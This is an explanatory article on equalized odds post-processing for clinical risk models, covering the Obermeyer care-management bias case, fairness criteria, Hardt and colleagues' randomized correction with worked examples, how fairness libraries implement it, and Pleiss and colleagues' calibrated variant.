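# Equalized odds post-processing in medicine: correcting group error rates by randomly changing predictions

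## Clinical risk scores, error rates and the equalized odds criterion

Equalized odds post-processing is a statistical method for correcting the predictions of a model that makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. It changes some of the predictions, partly at random, until error rates match across groups, but leaves the model itself unchanged. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it for machine learning in general in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and tested it on credit scores. The method is disputed in medicine because changing a prediction can leave a sick patient without attention or lead a well patient to have an unnecessary test.

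### From a risk score to a flag

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing attention and primary-care appointments. Because places are expensive, the health system uses a model to pick out candidates. The model gives each patient a numerical score that estimates their risk, and it flags patients whose scores are above a chosen threshold (a "positive" prediction).

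*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one such model. The health system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program, and it referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the program would help. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an intensive-care model that also uses a threshold. Every five minutes, the model estimates the risk that a patient's circulation will fail within twelve hours, and it triggers a warning if the estimate is above the threshold.

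Suppose a model of this kind scores 100 patients from group A, 20 of whom have the condition. The group's base rate, the share of its patients who have the condition, is 20%. At the chosen threshold, the model flags 16 of the 20 ill patients and 8 of the 80 well ones. Its true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of ill patients it flags, which is 80%. Its false positive rate is the share of well patients it flags, which is 10%. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends arithmetically on how common the condition is in the group.

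Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other. A stricter threshold might catch only 10 of the ill patients (50%) and flag 4 of the well ones (5%). A laxer one might catch 19 (95%) but raise 32 false alarms (40%). The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots every such pair, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The better the score separates ill patients from well ones, the closer the curve runs to the top left corner, where the model catches every ill patient and raises no false alarms. Choosing a point on the curve is a clinical judgement. For a serious condition that needs immediate treatment, Hoche and colleagues consider extra false alarms easier to accept than extra missed cases.

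Calibration is a property of the score before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients assigned a 30% risk turn out to have the condition. A score can be calibrated over all patients together and still be too low for one group and too high for another, so a fairness check tests calibration in each group separately.

### How a model comes to fail one group more often

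Suppose we add 100 patients from group B, of whom 40 are ill. The same model flags 24 of the 40 ill patients (60%) and 6 of the 60 well patients (10%). It misses 40% of the ill patients in group B, compared with 20% in group A. The pooled figure, 40 of 60 ill patients flagged, does not show this gap.

One common cause is too little training data from some groups. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* that a melanoma detector may do badly on dark skin if its training images show mostly light skin. The care-management model had a different, less obvious fault. Its developer trained it to predict each patient's medical spending in the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Race was not among its inputs.

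Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their health records. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 against 3.8 on average). Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score. Yet the scores were close to calibrated for spending. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Spending did not reflect need equally in the two groups, because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed this gap to barriers that poorer patients face even with insurance, and to Black patients' lower trust in doctors and worse treatment by them.

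To estimate the effect on enrolment, the study simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients whom the model would enrol automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study did not report true positive rates, but the simulation shows a similar disparity, since the model was passing over Black patients who needed the program more than the White patients it selected. Doctors corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% when a simulation chose randomly among patients with similar scores.

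An error rate counts mistakes against whatever the records treat as the truth, so this case matters for every error rate discussed below. The care-management model would have passed a calibration check that used spending as the truth. The problem also arises for groups not defined by race. Hoche and colleagues had no direct record of circulatory failure, so they defined it by blood lactate and low arterial pressure. They then noticed that predictions might be inaccurate for neurological patients because drugs keep these patients' blood pressure up.

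Obermeyer and colleagues tried to correct the disparity by changing the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. In their experiments, Black patients made up 14.1% of patients in the top 3% of scores when the model was trained on spending, and 26.7% when it was trained on chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training on an index that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, still without race as an input. When the paper was published, using such a label in the commercial product was a goal for a future round of development.

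The same month, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union, state regulators asked UnitedHealth Group to show that the model, which it sells as Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory. A news report in the AI Incident Database says they told Optum, the UnitedHealth business responsible for the model, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study.

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The relevant clause, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, creates an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination. HHS added in a letter on AI that the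 rule prescribes no particular steps for identifying these tools. The clause fits the 2019 case awkwardly, since the care-management model left out race and the duty to identify tools would cover it only through its age and sex inputs. A court voided the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS (2026) has told hospitals that the core protections still apply.

In July 2026 HHS removed a second federal safeguard by ending disparate-impact liability, which covers discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The department will still weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The change matters more for prediction models than its general wording suggests, because a model that excludes race but harms Black patients through its choice of label is close to a textbook case of effect without intent. LeadingAge,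 an association of care providers for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more hospitals and branches of medicine are giving up tools that use race. Equalized odds post-processing, by contrast, requires knowing which group a patient belongs to. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, a 2024 audit, found no agreed quantitative method for testing whether models already in use are biased.

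### Three criteria for treating groups equally

*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 fairness measures from 41 papers. Only 18 of the measures had been developed for health care. Three definitions of fairness are enough here. In these definitions, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags a patient, Y = 1 means the patient has the condition, and A is the patient's group, coded 0 or 1.

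Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of every group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

In the example, the model flags 24 of 100 patients in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal flagging rates. A perfect model would flag 20 and 40 and fail by more. A model that is useless for group B could pass by flagging the 20 ill patients in group A and 20 well patients in group B. Hardt and colleagues raised both objections in the context of lending and hiring, and they also apply to any disease that is more common in one group.

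Equal opportunity looks only at the people who have the condition, and requires the same true positive rate in each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The example also fails this criterion, with rates of 80% and 60%. The name comes from lending, where Y = 1 marked applicants who would repay and therefore deserved a fair chance at the loan, whereas in medicine Y = 1 marks patients who need care.

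Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people without the condition, so that both rates must match:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

In the example, the false positive rate among well patients is 10% in each group, as equalized odds requires, but the false negative rate among ill patients differs between groups, so the criterion is not met.

Equalized odds is appealing in medicine because ill patients have the same chance of detection in every group, and well patients have the same chance of a needless work-up. The model may still flag more people in a group where the disease is more common, and a perfect model always satisfies the criterion. Hardt and colleagues also argued that, because the criterion requires the same accuracy in every group, it gives developers a reason to collect better data on groups they have served badly.

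Medical papers do not always use the original definitions of these criteria, so it helps to check them in each paper. In their table of criteria, Hoche and colleagues define equalized odds as equal area under the ROC curve, but two groups can have equal areas while their true and false positive rates differ at every threshold in use. Xu and colleagues call equal opportunity a stronger condition than equalized odds, but it is weaker under the original definitions.

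All three criteria compare group averages, so they can be met even when two nearly identical patients are treated differently. Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, addresses this, but it requires someone to define which patients count as similar. Xu and colleagues regard this requirement as the main reason individual fairness is rarely used in practice.

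Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed in 2016 that a score cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when base rates differ between groups, unless it predicts perfectly. A hospital therefore usually has to decide which property it wants more. The proof has a short geometric form, which is easiest to see alongside the calibrated version of the method.

### Changing the data, the training or the output

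A developer who finds unequal error rates can act at three points. The first is the data. Xu and colleagues list oversampling the smaller group and giving its patients more weight, and they consider well-planned collection of new data the best option. Choosing a new label, as in the care-management case, also changes the data. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded from that case that the fitting procedure could stay the same but the data had to change.

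Developers can also intervene during training, either by adding a penalty for dependence on group membership to the measure of inaccuracy that the model minimises, or by limiting how far the groups' error rates may differ. Xu and colleagues also put deleting race from the inputs in this category, though it often achieves little because other variables, such as postcode, carry much of the same information.

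Post-processing acts on a model's output. Hardt and colleagues chose this stage to avoid complicating a training process that may already be elaborate. It also suits a hospital that bought its model from a vendor and cannot see the code or the training data. The hospital does need a sample of past patients with known outcomes to estimate the error rates in each group, and that sample has to record the right outcome. After that, the only patient information the correction uses is each new patient's score (or flag) and group, sometimes with a random draw.

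## How the method adjusts predictions by chance

Hardt and colleagues described two versions of the correction. One uses the model's flags, which suits a hospital that receives only a yes or no for each patient, and the other uses the model's score. They call the result of either version a derived predictor because it depends only on the original output and the patient's group. Two patients from the same group with the same score therefore have the same chance of being flagged, even if their records differ in other ways.

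### Two probabilities for each group

If the hospital has only the flags, the correction can distinguish patients within a group only by whether the model flagged them. A rule for the group therefore consists of two numbers, the chance k that a flagged patient keeps the flag and the chance g that an unflagged patient gains one. The chance that the draw reverses a prediction, called the flip probability, is 1 − k for flagged patients and g for unflagged ones.

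An ill patient can end up with a flag in two ways. Either the model flagged them and the draw left the flag in place, or the model missed them and the draw added one. The same holds for healthy patients. Writing TPR and FPR for the group's true and false positive rates, the new rates are:

new TPR = k × TPR + g × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = k × FPR + g × (1 − FPR)

The same k and g appear in both lines. The draw cannot single out healthy patients when removing flags, because a flag looks the same whether or not the patient is ill. If the hospital only removes flags (g = 0), both rates fall by the same proportion.

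Setting k and g to 0 or 1 gives four extreme rules: leave every prediction alone, flag nobody, flag everybody, or reverse every prediction. These rules are the corners of a four-sided region on the ROC plot, and values between 0 and 1 fill in the rest. Hardt and colleagues proved that the region contains exactly the pairs of rates that a derived predictor can reach. Its best corner is normally the model's own point. Random changes can move a group down or sideways from there, but never above the two lines that join that point to "flag nobody" and "flag everybody". For a group in which the model separates ill from healthy patients badly, the region is narrow and lies along the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. If the model does no better than guessing, the region shrinks to the diagonal.

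### The cheapest point that every group can reach

Equalized odds requires the groups to land on the same point, so the candidates are the points that lie in every group's region. Some always exist, since "flag nobody" and "flag everybody" belong to all the regions. Neither is any use, and the method therefore needs a way to rank the candidates. Hardt and colleagues use a loss function, which puts a price on each kind of mistake. With c as the price of a missed case relative to a false alarm, and two groups, the problem is:

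choose k and g for each group to minimise c × (missed cases) + (false alarms),

subject to equal new TPRs, equal new FPRs, and all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

The expected loss and the constraints are all linear functions of the four probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. A third group would add two more probabilities and one more region.

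In a new example, groups A and B each have 200 ill and 800 healthy patients. The model's true positive rate is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and its false positive rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. A missed case counts as five times as bad as a false alarm.

The model does better for A on both rates, and B's region lies entirely inside A's. The overlap is therefore B's region, and a linear program of this kind always has a best answer at a corner, so there are only four points to compare. Flagging nobody misses all 200 ill patients in each group, at a cost of 1,000 per group. Flagging everybody costs 800, and reversing B's predictions costs 1,240. B's own point, with 80 missed cases and 160 false alarms, costs 560. It is the cheapest of the four, so B keeps its predictions exactly as they were and A has to move to B's point:

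0.8k + 0.2g = 0.6

0.1k + 0.9g = 0.2

The solution is k = 5/7 and g = 1/7. In group A, a flagged patient has about a 71% chance of keeping the flag, and an unflagged patient has about a 14% chance of gaining one.

| | A before | A after (on average) | B (no change) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients flagged, of 200 | 160 | 120 | 120 |
| Healthy patients flagged, of 800 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 76% | 76% |
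| Cost, with a missed case at 5 | 280 | 560 | 560 |

On average, 68.6 patients in group A lose a flag and 108.6 gain one, so the draw changes the prediction for about 177 of the 1,000. Most of these changes turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Of the patients who lose a flag, 45.7 are ill, and of those who gain one, 102.9 are healthy. Equalized odds also requires equal false alarm rates, so the rule has to double A's false alarms as well as miss more of its ill patients. Nobody in group B gets a better prediction, an outcome that philosophers call levelling down.

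The answer depends heavily on c. If a missed case counts as much as a false alarm, the program minimizes the total number of errors, and the best solution is to flag nobody. That produces 200 errors in each group, 400 in all, compared with 480 at B's point. In group B, the model flags 120 ill and 160 healthy patients, so withdrawing all of those flags removes more errors than it adds. A's original flags, on 160 ill and 80 healthy patients, prevented more errors than they caused, but the correction gives A the same mix as B.

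So a hospital that asked for the most accurate rule satisfying equalized odds would get one that never flags anyone, which would be 80% accurate and have the same error rates in every group. B's point has the lowest weighted error only while c lies between 1⅓ and 8. Above 8, the best rule under the method is to flag everybody. Someone has to choose c on clinical grounds before the method can give a sensible answer. In this example, the method would be no use to a clinician who thought a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm, because it would flag everybody.

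In the example, the model is worse for B on both rates. When each group has the advantage on one rate, the method makes predictions worse for both. Suppose the model has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in group C, and rates of 90% and 30% in group D, with the same numbers of patients and the same weights on errors as before. Neither pair of rates lies in the other group's region, and the best pair they share is 75% and 25%. The method reaches it by flagging each unflagged patient in C with probability 1/6 and keeping each flag in D with probability 5/6. The gap between the true and false positive rates falls from 60 to 50 percentage points in both groups. Tang and Zhang (2022) state the general result in *Attainability and Optimality* that flags corrected by this method perform no better than the model did for its weakest group, and often worse.

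The correction assumes that the hospital knows each group's true error rates. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, arguing that a large, reasonably balanced sample gives good estimates, but medical subgroups are often small. With 200 ill patients in group B, an estimated true positive rate of 60% has a margin of error of about seven points. If the real rate were 66%, the correction would lower group A's rate to about 60%, leaving it six points below group B's.

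### Working from the score

A flag doesn't show how far a patient's score was above the threshold, so the random draw is as likely to remove the flag from a patient who barely crossed it as from one the model was nearly certain about. A hospital that has the scores can limit the draw to patients with scores in a middle range, leaving out the clear cases.

The procedure begins with a separate ROC curve for each group. For a score R and a threshold t, the curve of group a consists of the points

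C_a(t) = ( Pr(R > t | A = a, Y = 0), Pr(R > t | A = a, Y = 1) )

which are the group's false and true positive rates at that threshold. With a fixed threshold, a group can only reach points on its own curve. The hospital may choose a different threshold for each group, but the groups will have equal rates only at a point where the curves meet, and two curves may share nothing except their useless endpoints.

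Randomization also lets the hospital reach points below the curve. The hospital picks two thresholds for the group and, for each patient, uses the lower one with probability p and the higher one otherwise. It therefore always flags patients who score above the higher threshold, never flags those who score below the lower one, and flags those in between with probability p. The group's average rates lie on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the curve, at a position that depends on p. With the right thresholds and p, the hospital can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal.

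Suppose, for instance, that B's best point is still 60% and 20%, and that the hospital now has the scores for group A. At a strict threshold the model catches 50% of A's ill patients and flags 5% of the healthy ones. At a very lax threshold it catches all the ill patients and flags 80% of the healthy. Using the lax threshold with probability 1/5 and the strict one with probability 4/5 brings A exactly to B's point:

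TPR: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%

FPR: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%

All 140 patients above the strict threshold, 100 of them ill, keep their flags. The method randomly flags one in five of the 700 patients between the thresholds.

Other pairs of thresholds give the same error rates. If another threshold catches 90% of A's ill patients and flags 30% of the healthy, the hospital could flag two thirds of the patients above it at random and nobody below it. That rule puts only 420 patients into the draw instead of 700, but they are the ones with the highest scores, and each has a one in three chance of getting no flag. Hardt and colleagues noticed that more than one band works and, in their test on credit scores, chose the one containing the fewest people. That seems a doubtful rule for a hospital, since it can put the patients at highest risk into the draw when a wider band would leave them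 out.

A fixed p also makes the probability of a flag jump at the strict threshold. A patient just above it is certain to be flagged, while a patient just below it, in the 700-patient band, has a 20% chance. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) treats this as a violation of individual fairness. It proposes letting the probability rise continuously between the thresholds and limiting how fast it can change with the score.

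When every group has its own curve, the points that all groups can reach are those that lie under every curve. The upper edge of this shared area follows whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate. The best equalized odds rule lies somewhere on that edge, and a simple numerical search finds it once the hospital has decided how heavily to weigh each kind of error. At that point, the group with the lowest curve can usually keep a fixed threshold and do as well as the score already allowed. The random draw brings every other group down to the same level. *Post-processing Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on fair machine learning, describes this as artificially lowering the model's performance for the best-off group. No choice of thresholds can avoid this limit, because the score contains no further information about the worst-served group. Hardt and colleagues proved that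 if the score is the best possible estimate of risk, no rule of any kind that satisfies equalized odds has a lower expected loss.

### When the correction needs no draw

Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so the groups' points on the plot must have the same height but can differ in horizontal position. If the curves have no jumps, a horizontal line at any height crosses every group's curve, so one fixed threshold per group is enough.

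Curves drawn from real samples have jumps because each patient moves the rate by a small step, so an exact match may fall between two steps. The user guide of Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, gives an example that predicts readmission from the hospital records of diabetes patients and equalises the true positive rate between women and men. For women, the software flags every score above 0.110 and flags scores between 0.096 and 0.110 with a probability of 0.371. For men, it flags every score above 0.104 and flags scores between 0.099 and 0.104 with a probability of only 0.002, which is effectively a fixed threshold.

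A hospital that has only the flags still has to change some predictions at random, even for equal opportunity. In the example of groups A and B, the equal opportunity rule with the lowest weighted error leaves A alone and flags a random half of B's unflagged patients. B's true positive rate rises from 60% to 80%, but its false positive rate rises from 20% to 60%, adding 320 false alarms among 800 healthy people. If a missed case counts as much as five false alarms, the total weighted error is 960, compared with 1,120 for equalized odds, though a clinic would probably not accept the result.

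For full equalized odds, fixed thresholds are enough if the groups' ROC curves meet at a clinically useful point. The easiest case is when the curves trace the same line but reach each point at different thresholds, which Hardt and colleagues call "matching" curves. For example, if a score satisfies equalized odds until a data fault subtracts ten points from every patient in group B, the hospital can restore equality by lowering B's threshold by ten points, without any random draw. Curves that only cross are less helpful because the crossing may lie where the model misses too many patients or raises too many false alarms. A randomised threshold can then reach a better common point.

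Tang and Zhang studied when a fixed rule, meaning one that does not use chance, can satisfy equalized odds. Their result covers any fixed rule, including those that use everything in the record. Such a rule satisfies equalized odds only if it flags the same share of ill patients in every group and the same share of healthy patients in every group. Fitting a model for accuracy does not make this likely, and Tang and Zhang describe the condition as restrictive.

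Their small numerical example shows how a fixed rule can fail to equalize error rates. Its single yes-or-no feature can be read as a test result. In one group, 60% of ill people and 40% of healthy people test positive. In the other, 20% of ill people and 70% of healthy people do, so in that group a negative result is the sign of illness. Apart from flagging everybody or nobody, a fixed rule can only flag the positives or the negatives. In the first group, this gives true and false positive rates of 60% and 40%, or 40% and 60%. In the second, it gives 20% and 70%, or 80% and 30%, so the two groups' rates can't match. Changing some predictions at random can move the second group from 80% and 30% to 60% and 40%, which matches the first group.

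Tang and Zhang ran ten simulations of this case with 500 records each. An ordinary logistic regression was 71% accurate, but the largest difference between the groups' error rates was 100 percentage points. A method that didn't use chance, tuned to make this difference as small as it could, left a gap of 34 points at 55% accuracy. A randomised method that builds the constraint into training cut the gap to 3 points at 54% accuracy. Half the simulated people were ill, so both methods were barely more accurate than tossing a coin.

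They also proved that randomised post-processing can always reach equalized odds and still do better than guessing, as long as the flags carry some information in every group. If a model is no better than guessing for one group, that group's region is only the diagonal, and the method would reduce the predictions for every other group to guessing as well.

The negative result about fixed rules is weaker when records are detailed. A hospital could remove flags from patients in the band whose record numbers end in certain digits, which would match the rates about as well without a random draw. To a patient, however, the last digit of a record number is no better a reason for losing a flag than a random number.

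Tang and Zhang also compared methods on real data about income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit, none of it medical. The 2016 method violated equalized odds the least, though it did not have the lowest error. They proved in another theorem that training a model under the constraint can do at least as well as correcting its flags afterwards, because training can use every feature, while the correction uses only the flag and the group.

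### What the software does with a new patient

Two open-source libraries make the method easy to run. One is IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which takes predictions as flags. Its *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) uses past predictions and their true outcomes to calculate each group's error rates, then solves the linear program for the four probabilities.

The program in IBM's code has no setting for how much a missed case counts relative to a false alarm. It minimises the false positive rate minus the true positive rate, summed over the two groups. In a group with 200 ill and 800 healthy patients, a missed case therefore counts as much as four false alarms, so in the example the program would find B's point rather than flag nobody. This weight changes with the base rate. Where 2% of patients are ill, a missed case counts as much as 49 false alarms, and the code doesn't require anyone to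 judge whether that weight is right.

The code needs each patient's group at prediction time. It multiplies the number of flagged patients in the group by the flip probability, rounds down, and reverses the predictions for that many of them, chosen at random. It then does the same for the unflagged patients. In the example, 68 people in group A would lose a flag and 108 would gain one on every run, and only the choice of people would be random.

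Rounding down makes sense for a long list, but it fails for a single patient. One flagged patient multiplied by 2/7 rounds down to zero, so the code changes nothing. A hospital that scored its patients one at a time as they arrived would never apply the correction to group A, and no error message would appear. The code removes a flag only if a batch contains at least four flagged patients from A.

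*R/PipeOpEOd.R*, part of a fairness package for the statistical language R, adapts the same code but rounds up. In the version documented in May 2023, if the user has named group A as the privileged group, a lone patient from that group would have the prediction reversed every time. The package's alpha setting is meant to apply the correction at partial strength, but the code multiplies the probability of keeping a flag by alpha, when it should multiply the probability of losing one. At half strength, group A would lose 64% of its flags, compared with 29% at full strength. Anyone who uses such a tool in a clinic should first test it on cases with known answers.

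Fairlearn follows the method by using scores and making a random draw for each patient, so it can handle a single case. It also requires the patient's group as an input. According to its user guide, separate rules for each group might count as disparate treatment under US law in some settings.

To equalize odds, Fairlearn lowers a group's performance in a different way from the two-threshold band. It picks a point on the group's own curve, then ignores the scores of a set share of patients and flags them at random with a fixed probability. In the readmission example, with race as the group, the software ignores the scores of 44.5% of Asian patients, 31.1% of Hispanic patients, 10.7% of African American patients and 7.1% of white patients. Each of these patients has a 51.1% chance of being flagged. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score therefore has a 23% chance of being flagged,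 and one with the highest possible score has a 22% chance of being missed. For white patients, both chances are under 4%.

Asian patients lose the most because the model ranked them most accurately, so their ROC curve lay above all the others. For patients whose race is recorded as "other" or "unknown", the share of predictions drawn at random is at or near zero, because their curves determined the error rates applied to everyone. Limiting the draw to scores between two thresholds could have reached the same group rates while sparing patients with very high or very low scores. Fairlearn's guide stresses that assigning flags at random, regardless of score, is unacceptable in some applications.

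The hospital cannot set its own weight for a missed case in Fairlearn either. The library's reference pages list two objectives for equalized odds, accuracy (the default) and balanced accuracy. With the flags of groups A and B, the default would return the rule that flags nobody. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, weighs the errors as AIF360 does. Since version 0.13, Fairlearn has let users tolerate a small remaining gap between groups, but not for equalized odds. A smaller package, error_parity, offers a relaxed version of equalized odds and can calculate the weighted error of its solution using weights that the user supplies.

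Both libraries accept a random seed, a number that makes the computer repeat the same sequence of draws. Without one, rerunning the model on the same patient can give a different answer. Tang and Zhang point out that this undoes the correction, using the example of a loan applicant who asks the bank to rerun the model until the loan is approved. The same could happen on a ward. A patient in a band with a 1/5 chance of a flag would have a 67% chance of at least one flag in five runs. If staff always reran the model until a flag appeared, every patient scoring above the lower threshold would be flagged, and the groups' error rates would no longer match.

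Setting a random seed does not fully solve this. In IBM's code, the same seed reproduces the result for an identical list of patients, but adding one person can change whose predictions the code reverses. In Fairlearn, a hospital that processed patients one at a time with the same seed would give everyone the same random draw, which would turn the band into a fixed threshold. It is safer to draw one random number per patient and store it in the patient's record, which neither library does.

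## The calibrated version, which withholds some patients' risk estimates

The corrections described so far produce a flag. Many hospitals also show doctors the score itself, which doctors can take at face value only if it is calibrated in every group. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for narrowing the gap in errors between groups while keeping the scores calibrated. It withholds the model's estimates for randomly chosen patients in the better-served group and reports the group's average risk instead.

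### Why calibrated scores cannot have equal error rates

Ordinary error rates count wrong flags, but a risk score of 30% is neither right nor wrong, so Pleiss and colleagues used error rates designed for scores. The generalised false positive rate is the average score among a group's healthy patients. The generalised false negative rate is 100% minus the average score among the group's ill patients. If a model only gives scores of 0% or 100%, these equal the ordinary error rates.

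In a calibrated group, one rate fixes the other. Take 100 patients with a score of 30%. Thirty of them are ill, and each has a score 70 points too low, which makes 2,100 points. Seventy are healthy, and each has a score 30 points too high, which also makes 2,100. The same happens at every score, so the two totals are equal over the whole group. With μ as the group's base rate, this means

μ × (generalised false negative rate) = (1 − μ) × (generalised false positive rate)

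On a plot with the generalised false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the generalised false negative rate on the vertical axis, a perfect model sits in the bottom left corner. All calibrated scores for a group with base rate μ lie on a straight line from that corner with slope (1 − μ)/μ. The slope is 4 for a group with a base rate of 20% and 1.5 for a group with 40%. The line ends at the least informative calibrated score, which gives every patient the base rate and so has a generalised false positive rate of μ and a generalised false negative rate of 1 − μ.

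Equalized odds requires both groups to sit at the same point. Their lines start at the same corner with different slopes, so they meet only at that corner, where prediction is perfect. A score that is calibrated in both groups can therefore satisfy equalized odds only if it predicts perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this theorem in 2016. It requires only that ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and likewise healthy patients, which is a weaker condition than equal rates at every threshold. Pleiss and colleagues proved that a score that almost meets all the conditions must be almost perfect, though their bound on how close to perfect it must be is loose.

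*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the conflict to demographic parity. It considers three conditions: a score has the same distribution in every group, the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning in every group. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of them.

These results concern a single score that must be calibrated and also have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2020 that a calibrated score can be compatible with equal error rates in the decisions made from it, as Elzayn and Goldin (2026) point out in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. A hospital could show doctors the calibrated score and correct only the flags. With the randomised correction, though, a doctor would sometimes see a patient with a 90% risk and no flag.

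### Matching one kind of error

Since the two groups cannot match on both error rates, Pleiss and colleagues require them to match on only one measure of error, while both sets of scores stay calibrated. The hospital chooses the measure, which can be the generalised false negative rate, the generalised false positive rate or a weighted sum of the two. Pleiss and colleagues assume that nobody can build a better model for the worse-served group with the data available, so the only way to close the gap is to move the better-served group up its own line, away from perfect prediction.

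For each patient in the better-served group, the algorithm reports the group's base rate with probability α and the patient's own score otherwise. The group's new cost is then a weighted average of its old cost and the cost of giving everyone the base rate, which leads to

α = (worse-served group's cost − better-served group's cost) / (cost of giving everyone in the better-served group the base rate − better-served group's cost)

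Suppose the base rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B, and the generalised false negative rate is 0.30 in A and 0.45 in B. Giving everyone in A a score of 20% would produce a false negative rate of 0.80. To raise A's rate to 0.45, the hospital replaces a randomly chosen fraction α = (0.45 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30 of A's scores with 20%. A patient in A with an estimated risk of 90% therefore has a 30% chance of being given a score of 20% instead.

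| | A before | A after (on average) | B (no change) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Generalised false negative rate | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Generalised false positive rate | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.30 |
| Patients shown their own estimate, of 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

About 60 of the 300 patients who lose their estimate are ill, because they are chosen at random from group A, where about 20% of patients are ill. A score of "20%" is therefore correct for them as a group, and the scores stay calibrated. The method can't correct scores that were miscalibrated to begin with, so a hospital has to fix those separately.

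In this example the gap in false positive rates also narrows, from 0.225 to 0.1875. Pleiss and colleagues write that equalising one error rate necessarily widens the gap in the other, but whether it does depends on the base rates. If B's base rate were 10%, its false positive rate would be 0.05, and the same correction would widen the gap from 0.025 to 0.0625.

Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal error rates when the hospital uses the scores to flag patients. If it flags everyone who scores above 50%, none of the 300 gets a flag, including the ill patients whose own scores were 90%. If it flags everyone above 10%, all 300 get one, and 240 of them are healthy. A hospital that acts on thresholds would have to check its ordinary error rates again after the correction.

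Sometimes no α equalises the false positive rates. If a hospital withheld every estimate in A and gave everyone there the base rate instead, A's false positive rate would be 0.20, the highest a calibrated score for A can have, but B's rate is 0.30.

### Heart disease, income and reoffending

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets, one of them medical. The medical dataset has 14 features for each of 906 adults in four places, and the task is to predict heart disease in two groups, middle-aged and senior adults. Because a missed case delays treatment while a false alarm leads to unnecessary care, they counted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm and equalised the weighted sum of the two error rates across the groups.

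The two age groups had nearly equal costs before any correction, so the method changed little and did little damage. Pleiss and colleagues called this the only one of their experiments in which the calibrated version could be a viable option. The result is weak evidence that the method suits medicine, because the final evaluation used only 10% of the data, about 90 patients across both age groups, and the result may not carry over to groups whose costs differ more.

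The three-to-one weight also doesn't affect α. In a calibrated group, the total points by which ill patients score too low always equal the total by which healthy patients score too high, so changing the weights multiplies both groups' costs per patient by the same number. Even when the weighted costs are equal, the age group in which the condition is more common will have a lower generalised false negative rate and a higher generalised false positive rate. The 2016 method matched both rates on the same data, but its scores were no longer calibrated.

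On the income data, the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, with an equal generalised false negative rate for women and men. The algorithm achieved this by making the predictions for men worse. The gap in false positive rates between men and women grew, and so did the overall error.

The third test used COMPAS, a tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Matsui Smola and Smola recount that in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both claims can be true because the overall reoffending rates of the two groups differed.

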